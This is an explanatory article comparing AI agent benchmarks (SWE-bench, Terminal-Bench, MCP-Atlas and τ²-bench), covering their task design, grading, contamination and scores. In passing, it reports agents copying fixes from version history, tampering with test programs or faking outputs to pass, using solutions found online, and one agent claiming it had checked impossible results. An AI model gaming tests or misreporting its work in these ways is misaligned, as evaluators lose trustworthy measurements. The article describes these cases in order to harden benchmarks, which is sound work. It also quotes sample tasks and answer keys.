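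Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher than 30%. OpenAI also did not publish its verdict on each task, so other researchers can't check its judgments or recalculate scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra (2026) objects to this omission in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* and proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

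Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly to the July audit. It had already removed some tests in February that it had included by mistake or that were out of date, such as ones that passed only in 2025, according to the code repository for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. The benchmark's page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, still describes it as resistant to contamination by design and doesn't mention the audit.

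Another tester, Artificial Analysis, had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because of a separate problem. Some models had copied the correct repair from the project's version history, The Decoder reports. A harness can prevent this. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes how the group deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off network access when it runs the older benchmark.

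### Current scores and what they measure

In February, OpenAI cited a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That was already close to 84%, the highest score possible without passing any of the tasks OpenAI found faulty. Models whose weights anyone can download are not far behind, with Steel.dev listing GLM-5 at 77.8% and Inkling at 77.6%. A three-point gap is 15 tasks, fewer than the number of nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, so it is weak evidence of which model is better at repairing software. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

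Scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. Better models probably do not explain all of this increase. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score in Scale's first runs. Scale's leaderboard now lists GPT-5 at 41.8%, probably because later runs allowed more steps and higher costs. Muse Spark 1.1 has the highest score on that leaderboard, at 61.5%. Some newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, had no published score on SWE-bench Pro as of September 2026, according to Morph, a software vendor.

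A high score on SWE-bench Verified is still good evidence that an agent can navigate a large Python project and make a small, clearly described repair. Contamination and faulty tests can't plausibly account for the whole rise from 2% to 80%. Brand and Denain concluded in 2025 that near-perfect scores would show that models can fix small and medium-sized issues on their own. Later evidence of recall weakens that conclusion for code the models have not seen.

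Newer benchmarks give some idea of how models perform on larger jobs in less familiar code. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, tested seven models on 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. The median reference solution changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, counting partial credit. On 80 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. Pigott chose the tasks because they were hard for current models, so these scores probably understate how well the models do on typical work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code from real companies, which is unlikely to be in models' training data. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold, resolved 38.8%, though on only ten tasks.

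A maintainer might also refuse a patch that passes every test if it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, grades whether a patch is fit to merge. Open-source maintainers wrote the criteria, and a patch that fails an essential one scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

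## Terminal-Bench: whole tasks at the command line

Terminal-Bench, like SWE-bench Verified, grades an agent's work by running tests. SWE-bench Verified runs them on a patched copy of some code, while Terminal-Bench's tests can check anything the agent has left on a computer. The agent works in a terminal, a text window for typing commands and reading the results, where it can install software, train a model or set up a web server. Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that supports computing research, led the first release in May 2025.

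### The parts of a task

Each task is a folder that holds the instruction, a recipe for building the container, the tests and a reference solution, which is a script that completes the task. The agent sees neither the script nor the tests.

*Terminal-Bench Task Design* describes the simplest public task, in which the agent must create a file, `/app/hello.txt`, containing "Hello, world!" A single command would solve it, and the tests only have to open the file.

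People who wrote early tasks sometimes copied the tests into the agent's container by mistake. The folder layout in Harbor, the team's newer harness, prevents this, according to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*. For recent versions, the team also runs automatic checks on every task, requiring that the reference solution get full marks and that an agent that does nothing get zero, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), an article by one of the benchmark's reviewers.

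### Installing Windows XP, from prompt to grade

*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes one unusually demanding task. The agent must install Windows XP, a 2001 operating system, on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the container. The instruction gives the location of the installation disc, the name of the virtual hard disk to create and the name of the administrator account, `tb-admin`. The agent must also provide a way to view the virtual machine's screen remotely. The agent has finished when Windows is waiting at its login screen.

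The instruction doesn't include steps for any of this. The main obstacle is that the Windows installer opens windows and waits for someone to click. To avoid this, the agent has to unpack the disc, add a file containing the answer to every setup question, add scripts that create the account, and build a new disc that can start the machine. If one answer is missing, the installer stops and waits, and the attempt fails.

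The installation then takes 30 to 60 minutes. The agent checks every few minutes until the virtual disk is larger than one gigabyte and has stopped growing. It then shuts the machine down and restarts it without the installation disc, so that Windows loads and shows the login screen.

The tests make three checks:

- They search the virtual disk for 12 specific Windows files, using a digital fingerprint of each.
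- They take a picture of the screen and compare it with reference pictures of the login screen. The similarity must be at least 85%.
- They look for the picture that belongs to the `tb-admin` account, which is on the disk only if the setup scripts ran.

An agent that only copied the 12 files onto a disk would pass the first check but would have no login screen. None of the checks depends on which commands the agent used.

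Bercovich gave the agent two hours, one of the longest limits at the time. The team left the task out of the official 1.0 set because it took too long to run.

### Only the end state counts

The goal of a Terminal-Bench task may be to install a package or get a server running, rather than to produce a patch. Passing therefore depends on many skills besides programming. In one task from the first release, the agent has to learn an unfamiliar encryption program from its manual. In another, it has to fit two peaks in a spectrum, a measurement of light from a material. The data file uses unusual units, and an agent that Terminal-Bench's developers tested looked for the peaks in the wrong places. It got impossible results, including peaks of negative height, but reported that it had checked them.

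Tests of the end state can still be too narrow, as some in SWE-bench Verified are. Bercovich reviewed a task in which the agent had to set file permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. One group of tests tried the operations as different users. Another checked the permission settings directly, so it could have rejected different settings that worked equally well.

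Some results also vary by chance. Bercovich wrote a task that involves training a model to represent words as lists of numbers. With a good model, taking "queen", subtracting "woman" and adding "man" should give a result close to "king". In 25 runs of Bercovich's own solution, "king" ranked anywhere from 1st to 40th among the closest words. A test that required a top-ten rank would have failed some sound solutions.

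### Versions 1.0 to 2.1

Some tasks in version 1.0 were unstable. One asked the agent to download a YouTube video, but YouTube kept changing its defenses against automated downloads, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next (Merrill and Shaw, 2025, *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*). An agent's score could therefore drop only because the website had changed.

The team released version 2.0 in November 2025, with 89 harder tasks that people and language models had checked more thoroughly. Even so, 28 of them had faults, which the team fixed in version 2.1 in May 2026. Nine relied on something from the internet that had changed since the release. Eight allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In others, the instruction did not match the tests. One task asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests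 required the output of Spark SQL, a different system, according to Terminal-Bench (2026).

The repairs raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold by 12.1 points, the largest gain. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on both versions and found that their ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Agents with nearly equal scores could still have swapped places.

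### Version 3.0 and the separate grader

By mid-2026 the best agents scored above 80% on version 2.1. In July the team released version 3.0, with 74 new tasks in seven domains. Agents now had to produce results such as chip designs, mathematical proofs, music scores and business decisions, and the best agent solved only 34.4% of the tasks.

Version 3.0 also changed where grading happens. Previously, the tests ran in the same container where the agent had worked. An agent with full control of that container could replace a program the tests relied on and make them report a pass. Bercovich cites an audit of five public terminal benchmarks that found agents could cheat on more than 15% of the tasks. Some of the methods were as simple as faking the expected output.

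In version 3.0, the harness saves a copy of the finished files from the agent's container and loads them into a second container, which holds the tests. The tests use their own copy of any program they need, so they are unaffected if the agent has tampered with one in its container. The team can also regrade the saved files if it later finds a fault in the tests.

Agents can use the internet throughout the benchmark, so a second container does not stop them from looking up answers. Some attempts on version 2.0 passed with solutions found online. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update*, the team decided to score such attempts as zero and to require a full trajectory for every pass. In version 3.0, the team also tells agents not to search for solutions, an instruction it calls "surprisingly effective".

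### Version 4.0 and the versioning rule

Reviewers of version 3.0 found that agents were failing some tasks only because they ran out of time or computing power. For version 4.0, released in August 2026, the team used a method from an earlier study of computing resources. They ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks should need, then chose limits high enough not to affect scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

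The team fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. Two of the eight had solutions on the public web, two made models refuse, two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility, and two were saturated. The team calls a task saturated when every class of model in every family of the latest generation solves it in all five attempts. In the Claude family, for example, both Opus and the smaller Sonnet would have to solve it every time. A task that the strongest models always solve can therefore stay in the set if a smaller one sometimes fails.

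Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions according to how much work an update creates for anyone with existing results. In a version number such as 4.1.0:

- A change in the first number means *rerun*. The tasks, instructions, tools or resources are different, so agents must attempt the affected tasks again.
- A change in the second number means *regrade*. Only the grading is different, so testers can apply the new tests to saved work.
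- A change in the third number means *reuse*. The update affects things like documentation, and the old results stand.

Version 4.0 changed both the resources and the set of tasks, so it needed a new first number and became 4.0 rather than 3.1. Under the same rule, version 2.1 would have needed a new first number, because it changed instructions and resources as well as tests.

The current version is 4.1, which Terminal-Bench's instructions for running the benchmark now use. It has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, so 4.0 results need regrading but not rerunning.

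### How the version changes the scores

Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0 using the same scaffold, Claude Code, so the 50-point drop reflects harder tasks. The table gives scores for six models on three versions. The 2.1 and 3.0 scores come from Terminal-Bench, and the 4.0 scores come from the leaderboard on *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project.

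| Model | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 points on version 3.0. Version 2.1 was close to saturation, so no agent could have beaten Opus 4.8 by more than 21.1 points on it. On version 3.0, the largest possible lead over Opus 4.8 was 78.9 points.

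On version 4.0 the lead grew again, to 20.9 points. Multiplying each score by the number of tasks suggests that Fable 5 solved the equivalent of about 25 tasks on version 3.0 and 29 on version 4.0, even though version 4.0 has eight fewer tasks. Opus 4.8 solved about 16 on both. The longer time limit and the repaired tasks seem to have helped Fable 5 more, though chance and different settings may explain part of the change. Grok 4.5's drop is harder to interpret because it ran in a different scaffold on 4.0.

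The scaffold also changes the score within a single version. On version 2.1, Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% in Claude Code, but Terminal-Bench lists it at 74.6% in Terminus 2, the project's own scaffold. Terminus 2 gives the model one terminal session and no other tools, so that it doesn't favor any developer's models. GPT-5.5 has at least three scores on version 2.1. OpenAI reported 88.0%, while Anthropic measured about 81% in mini-SWE-agent, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists 83.2% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by about seven points, which is more than Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on that version.

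### Current results

On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 64.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points for variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is second with 61.8%, but their margins overlap, so their order is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2%, though the full run cost about $3,300 with Astra and about $600 with Sol. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most expensive, at $9,600, and scored 12.4%.

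Artificial Analysis has tested some newer models independently on the same version. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1%. These scores may not be comparable with Snorkel AI's, because the two testers may have used different scaffolds and settings.

### Hard tasks and everyday work

*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu et al., 2026) argues that experts who write tasks to be hard tend to produce puzzles that differ from ordinary terminal work. The researchers built their benchmark from 80,870 terminal sessions that programmers had recorded and shared. Language models turned suitable recordings into 1,530 tasks, each with an instruction, a container and tests, and the researchers checked 200 of these tasks by hand. The reference solutions use 1,280 different commands, 91% of which do not appear in the solutions for Terminal-Bench 1.0 and 2.0.

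Chu and colleagues ran eight models on the 200 checked tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 62.5%. GPT-5.5 had scored about 83% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, ahead of Kimi K2.6 at 66.7%, but on the checked tasks GPT-5.5 solved 53.5% and Kimi K2.6 solved 57.5%. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.20.

Agents often failed because they didn't use the right tool. In 55.3% of failed attempts, the agent never ran a specialized program that the reference solution used. One agent needed to create a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents. It spent 56 rounds trying to assemble the file by hand, although two programs for the job were already installed.

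The correlation is weak evidence. With only eight models, a measured value of 0.20 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Chu and colleagues also ran every model in Terminus 2 but compared the results with officially reported Terminal-Bench scores, which may come from other scaffolds, and this could explain some of the reshuffling. Neither problem affects the difference in commands, which is good evidence that the older versions covered a narrow part of what people do in a terminal.

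Terminal-Bench's reviewers share part of the concern. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) criticizes people who take a task that models can solve and delete words from the instruction until the models fail, because the task is then hard only for lack of a fact. Bercovich wants every task to be something a professional would recognize as part of the job. But the guidelines for version 3.0 generally exclude tasks that an average undergraduate could solve within a few days. That rules out most of what people do at a terminal, so a low score on the recent versions does not mean that an agent is bad at routine work.

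## MCP-Atlas: finding and combining tools on real servers

In MCP-Atlas, an agent answers a question by calling tools on real servers, and a judging model grades the answer. Terminal-Bench, by contrast, grades only what the agent leaves on the computer. Scale AI, which also made SWE-bench Pro, launched MCP-Atlas in September 2025.

### Requests, servers and distractors

The benchmark has 1,000 requests written by experts, each a single message in English. Each task took an average of 4.6 hours of work, according to Bandi and colleagues. An expert had to solve each task with the real tools, and other reviewers then confirmed that it was solvable and looked for wording that revealed a tool or server. A request has to depend on outside information, and its answer should stay the same over time. In one sample from Scale AI, the agent must find the prices at which Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and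 Google first sold shares to the public, then calculate how far the lowest was below the highest.

The 36 servers offer 220 tools between them. About a third of the tasks fall under general services such as web search, maps and weather. Productivity tools (files, notes and messages) and coding tools account for 22% each, and databases and financial data for 12% each. Nearly all the tasks (98.6%) require at least two servers, and 47% require three or more.

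For each task, the agent sees only 6 to 37 tools from this collection, 15.2 on average. A correct solution requires an average of 4.1 of them. The rest are distractors, which look plausible but don't help. The request never names a tool, so the agent has to choose tools by their descriptions. It can make up to 100 calls per task.

### One task, from request to score

One published task combines a public source with a company's own records. The user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on how well people can control the ads they see, and for the date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate" among those that started between 2015 and 2023.

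The agent has twelve tools and can complete the task with three of them. One searches an archive of research papers, another searches the user's workspace in the note-taking app Notion, and the third queries a database in that workspace. The nine distractors are three more Notion tools, three for the messaging service Slack, two for looking up web domains and one that reads a stored collection of facts.

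The reference solution has three calls. The first finds the paper and its abstract. The second searches Notion for "advertising" and returns the identifier of a database. The third passes this identifier to the query tool and returns the campaigns. The request doesn't mention Notion or give the identifier, so the agent has to work out where the campaign data might be.

The answer key consists of five claims:

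1. The paper's full title.
2. The text of its abstract.
3. Three campaigns tie for the highest engagement rate, at 15%.
4. They started on June 24, 2022, September 20, 2019 and September 9, 2017.
5. Their localities are National, International and International.

The judging model compares the agent's final answer with one claim at a time. It gives 1 if the answer covers the whole claim, 0.5 if it covers part of it and 0 if it covers none of it. The mean of these scores is called the coverage:

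coverage = sum of the claim scores ÷ number of claims

The agent passes the task if its coverage is at least 0.75. Suppose an agent gives the title and abstract and reports the tie but gives only one of the three dates and no localities. Its claims score 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.70, so it fails. If it had also given one locality, it would have scored 0.80 and passed.

Scale AI has published two models' answers to this request. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaigns in the stored collection of facts, a distractor that held only information about a construction company. It told the user it couldn't find the data and scored 0.4. GPT-5 queried the Notion database, gave the earliest of the three campaigns as its answer, and listed the other two in a note. It scored 1.0. Without the note it would have scored at most 0.70 and failed, even though the user had asked about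 only one campaign.

### Only the final answer counts

The judging model isn't given a record of which tools the agent called. An agent would get the same credit if it found the abstract through a web search, took twenty calls instead of three or queried Notion first. This avoids a weakness of some older tool benchmarks, which compare an agent's calls with a reference list and so reject solutions that the list's author didn't think of.

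It also means an agent can pass by answering from memory, so the experts had to write requests that depend on outside information. And the grader can't detect side effects. If an agent accidentally changed the campaign database while reading it, its score on this task would be the same.

The judging model is instructed to accept a number within 5% of the one in the claim, or a percentage within one point. It checks only the listed claims, so an answer can probably contain other false statements without losing credit. Tasks have 4.7 claims on average. Because the pass threshold is 0.75, an agent can get one of four claims completely wrong and still pass, but one wrong claim out of three lowers its coverage to 0.67, and it fails.

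### Results for 20 models in May 2026

Bandi and colleagues tested 20 models on all 1,000 tasks for the May 2026 revision of their paper. Pass rates ranged from 40.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82.2% for Meta's Muse Spark. The table shows eight of the models, with the share of each model's failures due to each of three major causes.

| Model | Pass rate | Failures: called no tool | Failures: stopped too early | Failures: combined results wrongly |
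|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2% | 1.8% | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 9.1% | 3.8% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2% | 1.6% | 42.8% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 4.4% | 36.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 13.0% | 3.6% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 3.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| o3 Pro | 44.5% | 40.1% | 17.2% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 25.7% | 17.0% | 8.0% |

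The pass rates have margins of error of about two to three points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The order also depends on how much coverage is required to pass. With a threshold of 0.50, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would lead with 90.6%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 90.2% and Muse Spark with 89.6%. With a threshold of 0.90, Muse Spark would have 71.2% and GPT-5.5 56.4%. GPT-5.5 usually found most of what the user wanted, but it left something out more often than Muse Spark did.

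All the models had the same requests, tools and limit on calls, but their reasoning settings differed. Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.7 ran at maximum effort. o3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the two lowest scores, ran at their defaults, so their scores might understate what they can do. However, GLM-5.1 also ran at its default and passed 75.6%.

### Why the agents failed

The 20 models failed about 6,900 times in total. For each failure, a language model read the agent's trajectory alongside the reference solution and picked one main cause from a list of eleven. Four of the causes concern tool calls, and they account for 36.7% of the failures:

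- The agent called no tool at all (10.5%).
- It got an error message and couldn't recover (10.3%).
- It chose the wrong tool (9.0%).
- It chose the right tool but gave it the wrong inputs (6.9%).

The other seven causes, which Bandi and colleagues call cognitive, account for 63.3%. The most common is stopping before the work is complete (18.7%), followed by misunderstanding the request (15.1%), combining correct results wrongly (12.0%) and misreading a result (7.6%). Invented facts, faulty logic and ignored conditions make up the rest.

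An agent can't look up what is in a company's database without calling a tool. Calling no tools was the main cause of 40.1% of o3 Pro's failures, or about 220 of the 1,000 tasks. o3 Pro passed only about 57% of the remaining tasks, so not calling tools explains only part of its low score.

Some of the better models often failed by stopping early, typically after answering one part of a request and leaving out another. This caused 42.8% of failures for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 41.4% for GPT-5.4 and 36.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share fell below 4% in the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, total failures fell only from 232 tasks to 209, even though failures from stopping early fell from about 84 to 8. Failures from combining results wrongly rose from about 20 to 52, so the newer model seems to have often gathered the rest of the evidence and then made a mistake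 with it.

These labels are less reliable than the pass rates. An agent may make several mistakes in one attempt, and the diagnosing model has to pick the most important one. GLM 4.5's failure on the advertising task could count as choosing the wrong tool or as stopping too early. The diagnosing model is also given only one reference solution, so it may mislabel an attempt that took a very different route.

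The low figure for choosing the wrong tool suggests that distractors aren't the main difficulty, but this isn't conclusive because a distractor can also waste an agent's calls or lead it to give up. Running the same tasks without distractors would test this directly, but Bandi and colleagues leave that for future work.

Tool use was a bigger problem in the first evaluation, where Scale AI found that agents had called no tool in an average of 36.0% of each model's failures. That evaluation included many weaker models, and the middle half of them passed between 8% and 44% of the tasks, so the difference is probably mostly due to better models.

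### Different judges, different scores

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the main judge in the May revision. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers for comparison. Pass rates averaged 65.4% with Gemini as judge, 62.3% with GPT-5.4 and 63.9% with Claude. Each tested model's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge.

Much of this difference comes from how strict the judges are overall. GPT-5.4 gave all 20 models lower scores than Gemini did, and a shift shared by all models doesn't change their order. Muse Spark came first with all three judges, leading Claude Opus 4.7 by 3.1, 4.0 or 5.1 points depending on the judge. The order just below it was less stable. Claude Opus 4.7 was second with Gemini as the judge, third with GPT-5.4 and fifth with Claude Opus 4.6. That low ranking from the Claude judge is some evidence that it doesn't favor newer Claude models.

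Scores from different judges therefore shouldn't be compared unless they differ by well over five points. Scores from the same judge are easier to compare, though small leads near the top may still depend on which judge was used.

### The public and private halves

Scale AI published 500 of the tasks with their answers and kept the other 500 private. Of the 20 models, 19 scored higher on the public half, which could be a sign of contamination. The gaps ranged from −0.8 points for Kimi K2.5 to 9.6 points for GPT-5.4.

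Bandi and colleagues don't treat the gaps as evidence of memorization, and o3 Pro's results support this view. OpenAI released the model in June 2025, before Scale AI announced the benchmark, yet it scored 48.8% on the public half and about 40.2% on the private half. The public half is probably easier, even though the split was random. A difference in difficulty doesn't explain why the gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's, so training on the public tasks may still have affected newer models' scores.

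A model's score on the public half alone will usually be higher than its score on all 1,000 tasks. For most of the 20 models, the difference was between one and five points.

### Live servers and changing setups

The harness runs fixed versions of the server software in containers and restarts them between tasks. Scale AI also supplies fixed data for tasks that use files or a database. But many of the servers pass requests on to outside companies, which can change their limits, login rules or data formats at any time. These changes may make a few tasks impossible or trivial. Even on the same day, one agent may by chance run into a temporary error that another doesn't.

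A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by leaving out some real services. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) began with 5,588 server configurations and removed those that required a key, the password that an outside service gives its customers. This excluded many of the commercial services that companies use. It packaged the remaining 70 servers, with 527 tools, in a container that gives every tester the same setup.

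MCP-Atlas kept such services, which makes it harder for outsiders to run. Of its 36 servers, 20 need no setup, 11 need keys and five need keys and data, according to the benchmark's code repository. Steel.dev reports that an agent could solve about 18% of the tasks with only the 20 servers that need no setup.

Scale AI also changed the test in April 2026. It switched to a newer judging model, added retries after temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with the limit of 100 calls. Claude Opus 4.5 led the first evaluation with 62.3% and now scores 69.8%. The new setup probably accounts for most or all of the increase.

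### Scores since May 2026

As of October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 led Scale AI's leaderboard with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. The three are hard to rank because only about two points separate first from third. Eleven models now score above 81%, up from one in May.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also gives 85.8%, up from 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Mean coverage was 89.1%, so even if every passing answer was perfect, the failed ones must have averaged at least about 23%, which means many of them were partly right. Anthropic warns that the effort settings may have changed slightly since the test, so customers might not get exactly the same results.

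Scores from other developers' tests can differ more. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, reported 77.0% for GLM-5.2 and put Claude Opus 4.8 0.8 points ahead, according to CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard*. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 leads by 4.4 points, with 82.2% to GLM-5.2's 77.8%. CodingFleet attributes the difference to the harness, since each developer ran its own. The judge or the reasoning settings could also have differed.

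The leading model, Muse Spark, is made by Meta, which bought 49% of the benchmark's maker, Scale AI, in June 2025, according to *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*. Muse Spark came first with all three judges in May, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a biased judge probably doesn't explain its lead. But outsiders can repeat the test only on the public half of the benchmark.

High scores on MCP-Atlas are good evidence that an agent can find and combine information from several places, but weaker evidence that it can change a company's records correctly. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests the second skill in a simulated company with 47 apps. Agents have to follow written business policies, and the grader checks the final state of the apps. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 31.4%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. AutomationBench tasks also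 involve longer chains of calls, and the agent must meet every condition to pass, so the need to change records explains only part of the gap between its scores on the two benchmarks.

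## τ²-bench: serving a simulated customer under a policy

τ²-bench is the only one of the five benchmarks in which someone talks to the agent while it works. A language model plays a customer who needs help with an order, a flight or a phone. MCP-Atlas grades only the agent's answer, but τ²-bench checks what the agent has changed. Its maker is Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents.

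### τ-bench, the 2024 original

The name τ-bench comes from "tool-agent-user". Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built two domains, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each domain has the same parts:

- A policy, which the agent receives in its prompt. The shop's agent must get an explicit "yes" from the customer before it changes anything.
- A database. The shop has 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and the airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.
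- Tools for reading and changing the database.
- A user simulator, originally GPT-4. Its instructions, which the agent can't see, describe who the customer is and what the customer wants.
- A grader that examines the database after the conversation.

The tools enforce some of the rules. If the agent tries to charge a payment method the customer doesn't have on file, it gets an error. The agent has to apply other rules itself. For example, the airline's free baggage allowance varies with the customer's membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

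In one shop task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent can't do both. The simulator's instructions describe Davis as "in debt and sad today, but very brief", and say that in this case Davis will choose whichever saves more money but wants to know both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle and tell Davis both figures.

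The grade is the product of two marks, each 0 or 1:

r = r(action) × r(output)

The action mark is 1 only if the final database is identical to the expected one. The output mark is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the required information, here "54.04" and "41.64". The agent may look up records in any order and phrase its questions in any way, but it fails if it makes one wrong change to the database.

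*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these changes matter by comparing the number of actions in each attempt with the number in a correct solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing database change cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. The grading partly guarantees this difference, since lookups don't change the database.

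An agent can also pass after breaking a rule. If it returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm, the final database would be the same. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap and accept it because the check is fast and doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

The check works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. If the instructions didn't specify a payment method, for example, the simulator might choose a different one each time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each draft task, read the conversation and rewrote the instructions until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those the agent rarely or never passed.

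GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. It was also inconsistent, with only about a 25% chance of passing the same shop task eight times in a row.

### A customer with tools

In τ-bench, only the agent can act, while the customer provides information and makes choices. In technical support, the customer often has to operate the device. For τ²-bench, released in June 2025, Barres and colleagues kept the shop and airline and added a telecom company whose customers have faulty phones.

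The telecom agent has 13 tools for the company's records. It can look up an account or enable roaming, but it can't inspect or operate the customer's phone. The simulated customer has 30 tools for the phone, 15 that read its state and 15 that change it.

Barres and colleagues describe this arrangement as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. The process is partially observable because neither player sees the whole state, and decentralized because each player chooses its own actions. The full model is a list of seven items,

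(S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, T, R, U, M),

where *i* is either the agent or the user.

| Symbol | Meaning | Telecom example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The state: both players' databases and the history so far | The customer's account, the phone's settings and the conversation |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to player *i*: a tool call or a message | The agent enables roaming, or the customer turns off airplane mode |
| Oᵢ | What player *i* observes: a tool's result or the other player's message | The customer sees "No Signal" on the phone |
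| T | The transition function, which gives the new state and observations after an action | Turning off airplane mode changes the phone's setting and its status bar |
| R | The reward, from 0 to 1, for a given state | 1 if the phone is connected |
| U | The instructions for both players | The customer's scenario and the agent's policy |
| M | The messages the players can send | A request to check the phone's settings |

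The state has three parts:

S = S(agent's database) ⊗ S(user's database) ⊗ S(history)

The symbol ⊗ means that a complete description of the state must include all three. The agent learns about the customer's database only from the customer's messages, but its actions can affect that database. For example, when the agent enables roaming in the company's system, a phone that is abroad can connect.

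### How small faults combine into telecom tasks

Barres and colleagues didn't write each telecom task by hand. They wrote a collection of small faults and a program that combines them. Each fault comes with three kinds of function:

- Initialization functions create the fault, for example by turning on airplane mode.
- Solution functions fix it. These must be tools that the agent or the customer has.
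- Assertion functions check the result, for example that the phone has service.

The faults fall into 15 groups, with faults that can't occur together or that are alternatives placed in the same group. The program builds a task by taking at most one fault from each group and joining their functions. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues chose 114 with a balance of complaint types and fault counts.

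In 29 of the 114 tasks the customer has no service, in 36 mobile data doesn't work properly, and in 49 the customer can't send picture messages. Each task has two to nine faults. Picture messages and mobile data both depend on the phone having service, so the agent may have to restore service before it can address the actual complaint. A service problem takes an average of 2.3 actions to solve, a data problem 4.3 and a picture-message problem 6.0.

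The program also tests every task it builds. It starts with a working phone, creates the faults, runs the listed fixes and confirms that every assertion holds, according to *Tau3 Bench*, a website that explains the benchmark's tasks. Barres and colleagues also confirm that the problem persists until the last fix. These checks rule out tasks with no working solution, though the policy or the customer's instructions could still be unclear.

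In some telecom tasks the agent can't solve the problem and should transfer the customer to a human, and the grader checks that it does. In the other telecom tasks the grader checks only the assertions, so it could miss an unnecessary change to the customer's account. The shop's grader would catch such a change because it compares the whole database.

### One phone with two faults

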